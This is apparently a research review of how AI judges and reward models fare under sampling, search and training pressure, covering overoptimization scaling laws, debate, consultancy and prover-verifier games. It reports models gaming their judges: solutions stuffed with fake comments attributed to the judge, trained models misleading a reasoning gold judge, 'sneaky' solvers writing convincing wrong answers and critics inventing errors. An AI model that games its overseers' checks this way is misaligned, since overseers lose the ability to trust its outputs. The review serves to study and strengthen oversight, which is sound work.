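Samples, training and human work can all be measured in money, which is what most attackers run out of. Arcadia Alignment needed 52,500 model calls for one question with 50 solutions, 50 critiques of each solution and 20 rebuttals of each critique. Generating the text cost about $500, and judging it cost about $3.

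However, costs depend on prices and on the judge's design. Liu and colleagues found that training took about six times as long when the judge compared answers in pairs instead of scoring them one at a time. If accuracy were plotted against money spent, the pairwise judge's accuracy would seem to fall more slowly, even if each training step reduced both judges' accuracy equally. That may be a real advantage if the attacker has to pay for the judging, but it is no advantage if the judge's owner pays.

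Hours are the natural unit for a red team's effort, but they don't account for skill or tools. Someone who has already studied the judge accomplishes more in an hour than a newcomer does in their first, and an hour with a language model may yield hundreds of drafts.

### Equal KL, unequal effect

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) is the best-known attempt to put sampling and training on one axis. It studies how the true quality of answers changes as optimization against an imperfect judge increases. Measuring this with people would have taken a huge number of ratings, so the researchers used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human raters. They used this "gold" model to label pairs of answers, then trained smaller "proxy" models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, on those labels. They then optimized answers against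 a proxy and measured how the gold score changed. The proxy corresponds to the judge and the gold score to the truth, though the gold score measures quality rather than whether an answer is right or wrong.

With *d* as the square root of the KL divergence, two formulas fitted the results:

best-of-N: gold score = *d*(α − β*d*)

reinforcement learning: gold score = *d*(α − β log *d*)

Here α reflects how fast quality improves at first, and β reflects how strongly the judge's errors reduce it later. Both depend on the proxy and the method. For best-of-N, quality peaks at *d* = α/(2β). If α were 1 and β were 0.25, quality would peak at *d* = 2, which is 4 nats, or roughly the best of 147 samples. Larger proxies had a smaller β, so they could be optimized further before quality fell. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-N formula using data up to N = 1,000, and it correctly predicted the results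 of an experiment that went up to N = 60,000.

Reinforcement learning needed far more KL than best-of-N, both to improve the answers and to over-optimize them. Gao and colleagues suggest this is because best-of-N searches close to the original model, so its KL grows only with log N. In reinforcement learning, each step starts from where the last one ended, and KL grew roughly with the square of the number of steps. A model can also change in ways unrelated to the judge, which raises KL without raising the score, while a small, well-aimed change can have a large effect. Gao and colleagues concluded that KL should not be used to compare amounts of optimization across methods.

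They suggested the proxy's own score as an alternative axis. The two methods looked much more alike when plotted against it, although reinforcement learning started with a larger gap between proxy and gold scores and reached a higher gold score at its peak. The proxy score is a sensible axis for comparing two attacks on one judge, but it doesn't help much with comparing judges, since a score of 8 may be easier to get from one judge than from another. It also has a maximum. In the experiments by Liu and colleagues, most models eventually received the highest possible score from the judge that trained them, after which the score could no longer reflect further pressure.

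### What later work has confirmed and revised

Later studies have also found this rise and fall in quality. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the reinforcement learning formula also fits methods that train directly on preferences without a separate reward model. Liu and colleagues repeated the gold-and-proxy design with newer models and saw the same pattern when the judges scored answers without reasoning first. Larger judges delayed the decline but did not prevent it, and a KL penalty did not prevent it either. The 2026 study of robot-control models found a related effect outside language: as N grew, the selected actions were increasingly ones that the judge had overrated.

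For judges that did reason first, the gold score kept rising, but when Liu and colleagues read the outputs, they found that the trained model had learned to mislead the gold judge as well. This is a problem for the gold-and-proxy design because a rising gold score normally counts as real improvement. Gao and colleagues had warned that their models were too weak to manipulate a judge, and that their formulas might fail once models could.

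Khalaf and colleagues tried to prove that the pattern is inevitable. Their theorem says that as *n* grows in best-of-*n*, quality changes direction at most once. The theorem seems to require a smoother relation between score and quality than the paper states. Take a pool of 100 answers, ranked from lowest to highest score, in which ranks 51 to 60 and rank 100 are wrong and the rest are correct. The pool formula gives an accuracy of 89% at *n* = 1, 87% at *n* = 2, 90% at *n* = 5 and 37% at *n* = 100, so accuracy changes direction twice. A single change may still be typical of real judges, but a test shouldn't assume it.

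The main revision to the formulas comes from Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*. Gao and colleagues had found no clean rule for how their curves depend on the amount of data used to train the proxy. Aouad and colleagues derive one. If *D* is the number of comparisons in the training data and *K* is the KL divergence, the achievable gain in true quality grows roughly as:

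√min(log *D*, *K*)

More optimization helps up to about log *D* nats. Beyond that point, the judge provides no more information, and further optimization mostly exploits its errors. Ten times as much data raises the limit by 2.3 nats, which in best-of-N terms is about ten times as many samples. Taken at face value, though, the rule implies that going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 raises the best achievable gain by only about 40%.

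Aouad and colleagues used a 70-billion-parameter gold model, proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, and N up to 8,192. The predicted dependence on data explained between 95% and 99% of the variation in peak quality. The same rule held for best-of-N and for an idealized form of reinforcement learning that reweights a fixed pool of answers by their scores. This result is compatible with the finding that training uses KL differently, because they did not train any models against the proxies. It suggests that the mismatch comes from what happens during real training rather than from the choice between picking the top answer and reweighting all of them.

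Newer evidence also casts doubt on KL as a scale within a single method. Gao and colleagues found that models of two sizes peaked at almost the same KL. *Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF* (2025) studies training without a penalty for moving away from the original model. Its models with 1 billion and 6.9 billion parameters showed no immediate collapse at KL values where its 2.8-billion-parameter model was already badly over-optimized. That training method is unusually unstable, so the result may not apply to other methods. But a developer who has found a safe KL limit for one model should probably recheck it for the next one.

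### Nominal and applied pressure

All these axes describe how much optimization took place, but some of it may have put no pressure on the judge. Lee, Kim and Park (2026) study this in *When Can You Trust an Agent's Own Verifier?*, using a system where a language model designs machine-learning pipelines and gives reasons for its choices. When the model claims that a feature of the data matters, the judge removes that feature, retrains the pipeline and checks whether accuracy falls. The judge's score is the average fall across all the claims. The system searches for pipelines with a high total of accuracy plus λ times the judge's score, where λ is the weight on the judge.

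To measure how much the judge steers the search, Lee and colleagues define a pressure ratio:

ρ = average of (λ × judge's score) / standard deviation of accuracy

ρ is the average amount the judge adds to the total, divided by the standard deviation of accuracy across the candidate pipelines. If the judge adds 0.0006 on average and accuracy has a standard deviation of 0.05, ρ is 0.012, and a higher score from the judge hardly affects which pipeline wins.

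The weight in the settings file was a poor guide to adversarial effort. On a credit-scoring task, the nominal λ was 0.1, but a task-specific scaling factor reduced it to 0.088, and a rule that cuts the judge's weight when accuracy is low lowered the average to 0.030. In the ordinary configuration, ρ ranged from 0.007 to 0.089 across six tasks. With the rule switched off and λ raised to 20, ρ reached 41.7 and 63.7 on two of the tasks and was between 5 and 12 on the other four.

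Because the judge's score is an average over claims, the model could raise it by leaving out its weaker claims. Finding no sign of this in the ordinary configuration would not be evidence about the judge's robustness, because the model had almost nothing to gain from doing it there. It would be like testing the four hypothetical judges from earlier only at N = 1, where they all look the same.

The number of claims did not fall at high pressure either, but Lee and colleagues don't treat this as proof of robustness. When they told the model how the scoring worked and asked it to make fewer claims, it cut them by 18% to 35% on four of the six tasks. The model was therefore capable of this strategy, but the search had not found it. The search ran for at most 38 rounds, and its feedback never included the number of claims. A high ρ means there was an incentive to game the judge, but a fair test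 also needs enough attempts and informative feedback.

Lee and colleagues acknowledge that the ratio has weaknesses. It becomes very large when candidates barely differ in accuracy, which partly explains the 63.7. Because it is an average over time, it doesn't distinguish a short burst of strong pressure from steady weak pressure. It also leaves out any influence the judge has outside the search objective, and in this system the judge helped choose the final pipeline from nearly equal candidates.

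The researchers therefore also report how often the judge's term changes which pipeline ranks first. In the ordinary configuration this happened in 5 of 18 runs, always between pipelines with equal accuracy. With λ at 5 it happened in 14 of 18, and the winning pipeline's accuracy was 3.4 percentage points lower on average. The study covers one model and one judge, which the researchers built themselves. Repeating an identical configuration changed the number of claims by up to 11%.

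The ratio also can't serve as a common scale for all judges. When approval is essentially the whole reward, as in the debate-training study, there is no competing goal to compare it with. The underlying check is still useful everywhere. For example, in the 2024 experiments, a language model rather than the judge chose among the drafts, so N was only the nominal pressure.

### Access to the judge

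Two attackers with the same budget can apply very different pressure if only one can query the real judge. A developer training a model has full access to the judge, as Kenton and colleagues did. An outsider may have to optimize against another model that behaves somewhat like the judge.

In the earlier example, where each wrong draft passes with probability 0.1, checking 10 drafts against the real judge lowers the catch rate to 35%. Suppose instead that the attacker can only check drafts against a stand-in, and half of the drafts that fool the stand-in also fool the real judge. Once the attacker has found a draft that fools the stand-in, further drafts don't help, so the catch rate levels off at about 50%. On a graph, this plateau looks like robustness in the judge, but it is caused by the attacker's poor information.

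Lee and colleagues tested direct access by letting the model check up to four claims per round with the judge before committing to them. On the credit-scoring task, the share of claims that passed rose from 40% to 50%, while the judge's score on data kept out of the search fell from 0.034 to 0.016. Part of that fall may come from a scoring rule that penalizes small pipelines. Still, anyone looking only at the pass rate would have concluded that the model's reasons had improved.

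In experiments by Liu and colleagues, the success of an attack depended heavily on the stand-in. Their gold judge can be seen as the real target, and the smaller judges trained to imitate it as stand-ins. Some small judges were trained on the gold judge's scores and written reasoning, and others on the scores alone. Among the 4-billion-parameter judges, the two kinds agreed with the gold judge almost equally well on ordinary answers, at 85.9 and 85.1 on a scale where 100 is perfect agreement. But only models trained against the judges that had been given the reasoning learned to mislead the gold judge. GPT-4.1, a judge that played no part in the training, also preferred one of these models' creative writing to that of Gemini 2.0 Flash about 90% of the time. Agreement on ordinary answers is therefore a poor guide to how useful a stand-in is to an attacker, and keeping the real judge private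 may offer little protection if its written reasoning is public.

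## How judges fare when misleading answers are found by sampling and search

The results of sampling and search experiments depend heavily on whether researchers plot the judge's accuracy or how often the selected answer is correct. In one image experiment, the two curves moved in opposite directions over most of the range.

### Persuasive debaters and persuasive consultants

In 2024, Khan and colleagues found that selecting arguments to convince the judge made the judge more accurate in debate and less accurate in consultancy. At best-of-16, language model judges were 76% accurate with debate, 54% with consultancy and 48% without arguments. Human judges did better, at 88%, 78% and 60% respectively.

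The researchers also built 20 debaters from four language models. The debaters sampled different numbers of arguments per turn, from 1 to 32, and some revised their drafts after criticism from another model. GPT-4-Turbo, without access to the story, scored each draft by how strongly the draft led it to favour the debater's side when the opponent's argument was a one-line placeholder. A tournament gave every debater an Elo rating for persuasiveness. Each debater then argued against a copy of itself on new questions, and the researchers plotted judge accuracy against the rating.

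Judge accuracy rose with persuasiveness in debate because the more persuasive debaters had a larger advantage when defending the right answer. With consultants, selection helped the wrong answer more than the right one. Khan and colleagues suggest that models trained with RLHF already argue well for correct answers, which leaves sampling more room to improve their arguments for incorrect ones.

Some of the decline in consultancy follows from arithmetic. With *t* and *u* now standing for the shares of right and wrong answers that the judge accepts, its accuracy is again (1 + *t* − *u*)/2, and its approval rate is (*t* + *u*)/2. Since *t* cannot exceed 1:

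accuracy ≤ 1.5 − approval rate

*Empirical Progress on Debate* objects that the AI judge in this study believed the consultant about 90% of the time. At that approval rate, accuracy cannot be higher than 60%. Debate between two copies of a model has no such ceiling, because the judge always picks one of the two, which fixes the approval rate at 50%. The consultancy curve therefore partly measures how credulous the judge was.

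Other results also suggest that the gap between debate and consultancy depends on the judge. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, giving the judge a simpler prompt raised accuracy with consultancy but barely changed it with debate, which cut debate's lead to 7.3 percentage points. However, *Empirical Progress on Debate* reports that in a follow-up with a calibrated judge and trained debaters, accuracy still rose with the debaters' skill.

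The optimization pressure in the 2024 experiments also varied less than the range of N suggests. GPT-3.5-Turbo at best-of-16 won 77% of its debates against the same model at best-of-1, but the best-of-16 and best-of-32 versions of GPT-4-Turbo were almost exactly even. The choice of language model affected persuasiveness more than sampling did, so the debate curve mixes differences in capability with differences in optimization. The upward trend still remained when Khan and colleagues plotted only best-of-N versions of GPT-4-Turbo and Claude 2.1.

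It is unclear how far the trend extends beyond reading comprehension. The debaters could quote the story, and a program marked which quotes were genuine. Judges became less accurate when the researchers removed quotes. *Inference only debate experiments using math problems* found that debate slightly outperformed consultancy, but that more persuasive debaters did not make judges more accurate. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, the accuracy of AI judges fell from 84% to 77% with consultancy and from 85% to 79% with debate, although the fall with debate was not statistically significant.

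### Selecting whole solutions

Khan and colleagues assigned each debater an answer to defend. Arcadia Alignment instead had a model write its own solutions and measured how often the top-ranked solution was correct. It plots this accuracy against the judge's approval, from best-of-1 to best-of-20.

The main experiments used 28 questions: programming problems from LiveCodeBench, visual puzzles from ARC-AGI-1, and theorems from miniF2F to prove in Lean. Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote the solutions and a smaller model, Qwen3.6-35B, judged them. The experiments included only questions that Sonnet had solved in more than 5% and at most 60% of eight attempts, so that selection could make a difference.

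For each question, the group arranged its 50 solutions and their critiques and rebuttals in a tree. The judge gave each complete exchange a probability that the solution was correct. The group then worked backwards through the tree. In the version without rebuttals:

1. For each solution, it ranked the critiques by how far they lowered the judge's probability.
2. It calculated the solution's average score when the critic submits the most damaging of *m* critiques.
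3. It ranked the solutions by these averages and calculated the chance that the best of *n* solutions is correct.

The numbers *n* and *m* set the pressure on the two sides separately. The pool method described earlier gives the results for every combination of *n* and *m* from one tree.

Without a critic, more selection on LiveCodeBench raised the judge's approval but lowered the share of selected solutions that were correct. This judge hacking appeared with at most 20 samples and no deliberate attempt to deceive. On ARC-AGI, also without a critic, selection with the same judge raised correctness by about 20 percentage points.

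A curve of this kind starts at the model's ordinary success rate. It rises if the judge tends to rank correct solutions above incorrect ones, and falls if the solutions it ranks highest are wrong more often than the rest. The LiveCodeBench result therefore shows that the judge's top-ranked solutions were correct less often than randomly chosen ones. The result doesn't give the judge's catch rate, because the judge never had to accept or reject a solution.

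On LiveCodeBench, when this judge reasoned and voted eight times on each solution, the selected solutions were correct considerably more often than with one-word verdicts. The change made little difference when a critic was present.

### What critics and rebuttals added

Adding a critic lowered the judge's approval and raised correctness on LiveCodeBench and the Lean tasks. A rebuttal, in which the model defends its solution, raised correctness further on LiveCodeBench and ARC-AGI, but on the Lean tasks it raised approval and lowered correctness.

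Extra rounds also add text, so Arcadia Alignment tested the model without a critic but let it use as many thinking tokens as the longest debate used. Debate still did better on LiveCodeBench and ARC-AGI. Extra thinking did better on the Lean tasks, which suggests that the model needed more time to work out the proof rather than a better judge of its attempts.

Making the critic stronger had no clear effect. Selecting the most damaging of 10 critiques gave nearly the same average correctness as using an ordinary critique. The 95% confidence intervals, calculated by repeatedly resampling the questions, solutions and critiques, were too wide to show whether stronger critics helped or hurt. The average weights ten LiveCodeBench questions equally, and at about $500 a question, adding enough to detect a small effect would be expensive.

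The average also hides differences between questions. On five of the ten, stronger critics helped because they were better at finding inputs that made the program fail. On another, even the strongest critics could not find such an input, and selecting among them made things worse.

In one example, a counterexample greatly changed the judge's estimate. The problem asked how many steps a random walk takes on average to visit every point of a branching network, and a wrong solution used a formula that happened to match the sample answer. The judge gave the solution a 59% chance of being correct after a critique that found no counterexample, and a zero chance after a critique that found one. The second critique considered a network with two branches of one point each, for which the formula gives 6, and claimed that the true answer was 4. The judge was right to reject the solution but relied on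 a miscalculation, because the true answer is 5: one step to reach the first end and an average of four more to reach the other.

A follow-up comment on the results offers another explanation for the weak effect of stronger critics. Extra critiques can help either by being averaged, which gives a less noisy estimate of how the judge sees a solution, or by letting the critic search for the most damaging one. The comment reports that averaging had a large effect, while searching had almost no effect except on LiveCodeBench with rebuttals. In the main experiment, even the "unoptimized" critic's score was an average over all 50 critiques of the solution. A training run that shows the judge one critique per solution would lose much of the benefit of averaging.

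The main patterns held for several other models and judges, and for 30 more questions chosen at random from those that Sonnet sometimes solved. But Arcadia Alignment turned off the debaters' reasoning to save money. Critics often listed several flaws that didn't exist before reaching a real one, and the group thinks this made the judge distrust them. Critics that could reason first might do better, and so might be worth optimizing. Some of the curves with a critic were also starting to bend downwards, so the group's finding that critics reduce judge hacking may not hold at higher optimization pressure.

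### A judge that sees 4 of 36 cells

A 2026 experiment with images varied the pressure from none to the maximum. The judge was a small neural network that sorted images into ten classes after seeing four of each image's 36 cells. The researchers trained it on randomly chosen cells and then froze it. A consultant that could see the whole image named a class and chose which four cells to show the judge. In debate, an opponent chose two of the four, trying to lower the judge's confidence in the named class.

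The researchers used quantilizers to vary the optimization pressure. The consultant ranked all 58,905 possible sets of 4 cells from the 36 by how confident each would make the judge, then picked one at random from the top *k*. It named the class that the judge favoured on average across those *k* sets. With *k* = 1 the consultant showed the cells that made the judge most confident, and with *k* = 58,905 it showed random cells. Debaters applied the same rule to each of their moves.

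The experiment used handwritten digits, pictures of clothing and colour photographs. Each set also had an altered version in which simple linear methods could do no better than guessing. The table gives the share of images for which the named class was correct in the version of debate where the two sides take turns choosing one cell at a time.

| Images | No pressure | Consultancy at full pressure | Debate at full pressure |
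|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | 93.5% | 90.4% | 95.3% |
| Digits, altered | 94.7% | 72.0% | 93.3% |
| Clothing | 79.4% | 72.6% | 79.6% |
| Clothing, altered | 72.5% | 50.6% | 73.6% |
| Photographs | 49.1% | 40.9% | 47.8% |
| Photographs, altered | 44.4% | 31.5% | 40.3% |

Judge accuracy under consultancy fell by 3.1 to 22.8 percentage points as pressure rose. Accuracy under debate was much more stable, although it fell about four points on the altered photographs. A test at full pressure would show debate leading consultancy by up to 22.9 points. But when both debaters were equally optimized, debate beat the unoptimized consultant by at most 2.9 points at any level of pressure. In this setting, a developer who could stop the consultant from optimizing would get nearly all of debate's benefit.

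The unoptimized consultant is a stronger baseline than it sounds, because it names the class the judge prefers on average over all 58,905 selections. On the digits, the judge's accuracy was 60.6% from one random selection and 93.5% after averaging over all of them. The researchers concluded that the opponent helped mainly by keeping the consultant away from rare selections that fooled the judge. This fits the follow-up to Arcadia Alignment's experiment, where averaging over critiques also helped more than searching for the strongest one.

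Averaging works well here because random cells usually carry some information about the image. The researchers doubt that this is true of most real tasks. For example, random lines from a book rarely help answer a specific question about it.

The experiment also measured how often the judge's verdict was right after it saw the chosen cells. On the altered digits, judge accuracy rose from 58% with random cells to a peak of 79%, then fell to 72% at full pressure. Over the same range, the consultant went from naming the correct class 95% of the time to 72%. A moderately optimized consultant showed the judge clearer evidence while naming the wrong class more often. On five of the six sets of images, judge accuracy did not peak until 78% to 95% of the way to full pressure. Researchers who plotted only judge accuracy and stopped before the peak would have concluded that optimization was helping.

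### Training the judge on the format

The researchers then trained new judges on the evidence each format produced, so that the judges could learn how consultants or debaters choose cells. These judges also saw which class the consultant had named. In each format, the search could cover 1,296 options per image.

Debate's large advantage disappeared on the altered clothing images. The named class was correct 75.5% of the time with consultancy and 75.4% to 76.2% of the time with two-turn debate, depending on the scoring rule. Four-turn debate did worse, at 65% to 68%. Judges that saw the same cells without being told who had chosen them did about as well as ordinary debate judges, which suggests that debate judges made little use of the contest between the two sides.

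More search also no longer hurt consultancy. In further runs on the altered clothing images, the consultant named the right class 73.6% of the time when it searched 324 selections and 76.6% when it searched 1,296. On the photographs, increasing the search from 144 to 1,296 selections raised this figure from 44.9% to 47.0%. Each judge had trained at the level of search it then faced, so these results do not show that a trained judge would withstand a sudden increase in pressure.

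The comparison with the frozen judge is also inexact, because the frozen judge faced a consultant that could search all 58,905 selections, and the trained judges had a different design as well as more information. The researchers also had the correct label for every training image. Developers often don't know the answers to the questions they most need a judge for, so the frozen judge may be closer to their situation.

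The result still matters for interpreting debate experiments. If debate beats consultancy only when the judge has never encountered optimized evidence, its advantage may come from reducing how much that evidence misleads an unprepared judge. The theoretical case for debate rests on a stronger claim, that an opponent lets a judge with limited computing power reach correct verdicts on problems it could not check with only one side's help.

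### When a flat curve is bad news

*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) tested judges that decide whether a model's response to a harmful request is itself harmful. Researchers who test model safeguards usually count an attack as successful if the judge flags any response, so a harmless response that the judge flags corresponds to a wrong answer that a judge accepts.

People labelled 6,642 responses from five attack methods and four models. The researchers then compared four judges with these labels on a subset containing equal numbers of harmful and harmless responses, where guessing would give 50%. Many results were close to 50%. One judge was right 45% of the time on one model's responses to unmodified requests and 58% on another's. Changing the threshold for flagging a response would not have fixed the problem. Another judge scored a random harmful response above a random harmless one between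 48% and 64% of the time, depending on the attack.

The near-chance results are partly due to how the researchers chose the responses. To save labelling effort, they had people label only responses that a fifth judge had already flagged. Suppose a judge reviews 10,000 responses, of which 100 are harmful, and flags all 100 along with 100 harmless ones. Its overall accuracy is 99%. If a test keeps only the 200 flagged responses, its accuracy drops to 50%, and any other judge that makes the same mistakes also scores 50%. The near-chance results therefore do not show how the judges perform on all responses.

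After a long search, a judge's flag can be weak evidence that a response is harmful. Only 1,437 of the labelled responses, about 22%, were harmful (the paper's text swaps the percentages for the harmful and harmless groups). One of the attack methods makes up to 10,000 attempts per request. If a judge wrongly flags one harmless response in 1,000, then 10,000 attempts would produce about ten false flags even if the model never gave a harmful response. In one comparison, this method seemed the most successful, but it came last once the researchers corrected for false flags. They recommend collecting several flagged responses per request instead of stopping at the first.

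The researchers also tracked judge accuracy as the attacks progressed, and found that it stayed flat or fluctuated. The same shape could describe a very good judge or a very bad one, depending on the quantity plotted:

| Quantity plotted against effort | Judge that guesses at random | Perfect judge |
|---|---|---|
| Catch rate when any of N wrong drafts may pass | Falls towards zero | Flat at 100% |
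| Accuracy on equal numbers of good and bad answers | Flat at 50% | Flat at 100% |
| Correctness of the answer the judge scores highest | Flat at the model's usual success rate | Rises |

In *A Coin Flip for Safety*, judge accuracy was already so low that further optimization had little room to reduce it. A flat curve near 50% shows that the judge was poor on these responses from the start, but it provides almost no evidence about how well the judge resists optimization pressure.

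A flat curve at high accuracy can also mislead if the attack never targeted the judge. The paper classifies three of the five methods as not using a judge's feedback. More steps of such an attack may change the model's responses without making them better at fooling a judge. Neither the judges' scores nor the harmfulness that people saw in the responses rose consistently during the attacks, so later steps may have added very little pressure. Because of the filtering, accuracy among the flagged responses could also stay the same while the number of mistakes grew, if an attack produced many more false flags in its later stages.

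Best-of-N avoids part of this problem when the judge under test selects the answer, because the selected answer's score then rises with N unless the judge gives every draft the same score. For other attacks, researchers could run the same attack on a judge they know is easy to fool. If that judge's accuracy also stays flat, the attack is probably too weak or aimed at something else, and the original curve is not evidence of robustness.

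## How judges fare when models are trained against them

Sampling can only pick from answers that the original model already gives. If a model writes a certain kind of misleading solution once in a million attempts, best-of-100 will almost never find one. Training can gradually make that kind of solution more common, until after thousands of steps it becomes the model's usual answer. Training broke many of the judges in the experiments below, and a judge's accuracy on a fixed set of answers poorly predicted whether it would break.

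### Counting the steps to an exploit

In 2024, Kirchner and colleagues at OpenAI measured a judge's strength by how many training steps it took to break it. They trained a large model from the GPT-4 family to solve grade-school mathematics problems in two roles. In the helpful role, it earned rewards for correct solutions that a much smaller judge found convincing. In the "sneaky" role, it earned rewards for incorrect solutions that the judge found convincing. The training ran in rounds:

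1. The judge learned to tell correct solutions from incorrect ones, using a mixture of solutions from the original model and from the models of earlier rounds.
2. The researchers froze the judge and trained the solver against it in both roles.
3. They added the new solutions, including the wrong ones that had fooled the judge, to the judge's training data and began the next round.

Both models went back to their original weights at the start of each round, so only the judge's training data changed between rounds. If the judge took longer to fail in a later round, it had learned from the earlier attacks.

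The sneaky role needed more steps in later rounds, but one model played both roles, so its work in the helpful role might have slowed it down. The researchers therefore trained separate attackers under three reward rules. Under two of the rules, an attack counted as successful once 95% of the attacker's solutions were wrong and the judge scored the wrong ones as highly as the helpful model's correct ones. The third rule rewarded the attacker only for the judge's score, and an attack counted as successful once fewer than 20% of the solutions were correct.

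Larger judges were harder to break. When a judge was trained with a hundredth of the solver's training compute, no attack succeeded within 8,000 steps in any round after round 0. When it was trained with only a thousandth, two of the three attacks could still break it until round 4. The attacks that failed might have succeeded with more steps.

Making the judge larger did not always help. Judges as large as the solver did not become more robust over the rounds, perhaps because a model can more easily predict the mistakes of a similar judge. Judges with a ten-thousandth of the solver's compute made training unstable. Kirchner and colleagues could not rule out that poorly chosen settings caused both failures.

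The number of steps also depended on the reward rule used during the rounds. Under a rule that put whether a solution was correct ahead of how convincing it was, the judge became easier to break between rounds 1 and 3. The researchers think that helpful and sneaky solutions soon differed in style, so the judge could do well in training by recognizing style and learned little about correctness.

As a second measure, Kirchner and colleagues plotted a balanced best-of-*n* curve. For each *n*, they combined *n*/2 correct and *n*/2 incorrect solutions to a problem and checked whether the solution the judge rated highest was correct. Because half the solutions are always correct, a judge that guesses scores 50% at every *n*, and a more accurate solver cannot by itself raise the curve. Later judges did better on this test too.

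### What people could check

Kirchner and colleagues also asked 75 people to judge solutions within 45 seconds each, and collected 15,983 verdicts. When the researchers trained the solver only to reach correct final answers, its solutions became hard to follow. According to OpenAI's *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of language model outputs* (2024), people made nearly twice as many errors on these solutions as on less optimized ones. Solutions from the helpful role became easier to judge over the rounds, and by the end people judged them about as well as the original model's. However, this method improved the solver's accuracy only half as much as training for correct answers alone.

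The study also reports that people judged the sneaky solutions less accurately in later rounds, which would mean that wrong answers optimized against a small model also fool people. This finding comes from an earlier pilot that Kirchner and colleagues describe as potentially flawed. Ten people judged the solutions over a month, in order from the earliest round to the latest. Fatigue alone could have caused the decline, and practice could have hidden part of a real one. The main study, with 75 people, did not include sneaky solutions.

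In 2026, Kim and Lee avoided most of the loss of accuracy by having one model solve the problem and a second rewrite the solution in a form the judge can check, keeping the same final answer. The rewritten solutions were correct 56.9% of the time, compared with 57.0% for the solver alone and 22.3% for a model trained with a method like Kirchner and colleagues'. That last model could not reason before writing its proof, which may explain part of its lower score. A sneaky rewriter needed more steps to fool the judge in the second round than in the first, but Kim and Lee ran no tests with people.

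### The Matthews correlation coefficient

Kirchner and colleagues could retrain their judge between rounds because they knew the correct answers. In their 2026 study of debate training, Kenton and colleagues kept the judge frozen and used the correct answers only to measure what happened, which is closer to the position of a developer who has no answer key. They tracked the judge with the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC):

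MCC = (TP × TN − FP × FN) / √((TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN))

TP is the number of correct answers the judge accepted, TN the number of wrong answers it rejected, FP the number of wrong answers it accepted, and FN the number of correct answers it rejected. The coefficient is 1 if every verdict is right, 0 if the verdicts are unrelated to the truth, and −1 if every verdict is wrong.

The formula is easier to interpret in terms of the catch rate *c*, the false-alarm rate *f*, the share of wrong answers *w* and the judge's approval rate *a*:

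MCC = (*c* − *f*) × √(*w*(1 − *w*) / (*a*(1 − *a*)))

The first part is how much more often the judge rejects wrong answers than correct ones. In the earlier example with 1,000 answers, the MCC falls from 0.78 to 0.23 as the catch rate drops sharply, while accuracy barely changes, so the MCC is a much clearer warning sign.

The MCC also depends on the share of answers that are wrong, so it can fall even when the judge hasn't changed. A judge with an 80% catch rate and a 10% false-alarm rate has an MCC of 0.70 when 35% of answers are wrong, 0.68 when 25% are wrong, and 0.45 when 5% are wrong. In the debate-training study, the share of wrong answers only fell from a little over a third to about a quarter, so this effect was probably small. For a model that rarely makes mistakes, though, a falling MCC could mean that the model had improved. Reporting the catch rate and false-alarm rate alongside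 the MCC would show whether the judge had changed.

### Bare solutions and critiques

The judge in the debate-training study saw a solution alone, a solution with a critique, or a solution with a critique and a rebuttal. A single model learned to write the solutions, critiques and rebuttals. It could reason privately before each turn, but the judge saw only the final text. The solver's reward was the share of the judge's eight votes that favoured its solution, and the critic's reward was the remaining share. For comparison, the researchers trained a model with an automatic answer checker in place of the judge.

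With bare solutions, the judge's approval kept rising while its MCC fell steadily. The model's accuracy rose at first and then declined. By 30% of the way through training, about 90% of its solutions contained fake comments attributed to the judge or a critic, and by 60% nearly all of them did. The judge's written assessments shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial.

When the judge also saw a critique, its MCC stayed stable for much longer, and the model's accuracy levelled off instead of falling. The peak was also slightly higher:

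| Source of the reward | Training runs | Peak accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Judge sees a bare solution | 3 | 72.6% |
| Judge sees a solution and a critique | 4 | 74.7% |
| Answer checker | 1 | 77.3% |

Adding the critique closed about 45% of the gap between the judge and the answer checker. This estimate is uncertain because the top figure comes from a single run. Kenton and colleagues calculate a 99.87% probability that debate had the higher peak, but they acknowledge that this is overconfident because it treats several answers to the same question as independent.

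Comparing peaks also makes the bare solution look better than it would in practice, since a developer without the correct answers would probably train past the peak. Doing so lowers accuracy only slightly with a critique, but with bare solutions it can lower accuracy by much more than the two percentage points that separate the peaks.

A stable approval rate can mean that learning has stopped, or that solver and critic are improving at the same pace. To tell these apart, Kenton and colleagues matched solvers with critics from slightly earlier or later in training. The solver improved for about the first 40% of training and the critic for about the first 25%. After that, neither clearly gained on the other, and they didn't obviously cycle through strategies to beat each other's latest one.

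Tricks that worked on the judge also carried over to new questions more easily than mathematical skill did. The gap in reward between training questions and unseen ones was much smaller with the judge than with the answer checker. Kenton and colleagues suggest that a judge tends to make similar mistakes on every question, while each question needs its own mathematics. If so, a few questions where the judge is easy to fool could spoil a model's answers to many others.

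### A weaker judge and a rebuttal

Adding a rebuttal gave no advantage with the normal judge, whose performance was already holding up. Kenton and colleagues then made it harder for the judge to solve the problems itself by turning off its private reasoning and limiting its replies to fewer than 50 words. The weakened judge's MCC held up worst with solutions alone, better with a critique, and best with a critique and a rebuttal. The model's accuracy followed the same order.

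Training against the weakened judge with a rebuttal produced nearly the same accuracy as training against the normal judge with only a critique. The weakened judge's MCC started lower but fell at about the same rate. The researchers infer that the rate of decline may matter more than the starting level for keeping a model accurate, although a lower level slows learning. A test at the start of training would have ranked the weakened judge clearly lower and would not have shown that the final models would be so similar.

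By contrast, *When does debate help a weak judge?* found that, without training, a solution and one opening speech from the critic worked as well as a longer exchange with rebuttals. The critic in that experiment could agree with the solution, while the critic in the debate-training study always earned more when the judge rejected it. Against the weakened judge, the trained critic often invented errors or misquoted the solver. Rebuttals may help more when the critic has learned to mislead the judge.

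Kenton and colleagues also tried instructing the solver to give wrong answers. Training overrode the instruction, and the solver's peak accuracy was similar to that of a solver trained without it, apparently because solving the problem was an easier way to win approval than defending a wrong answer. When they told the critic to push the weakened judge towards the wrong verdict, the judge did worse but the solver improved about as much as before. The researchers call this a relatively mild stress test. Deception learned during earlier training might be harder to remove.

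### Formats that failed and limits on the critic

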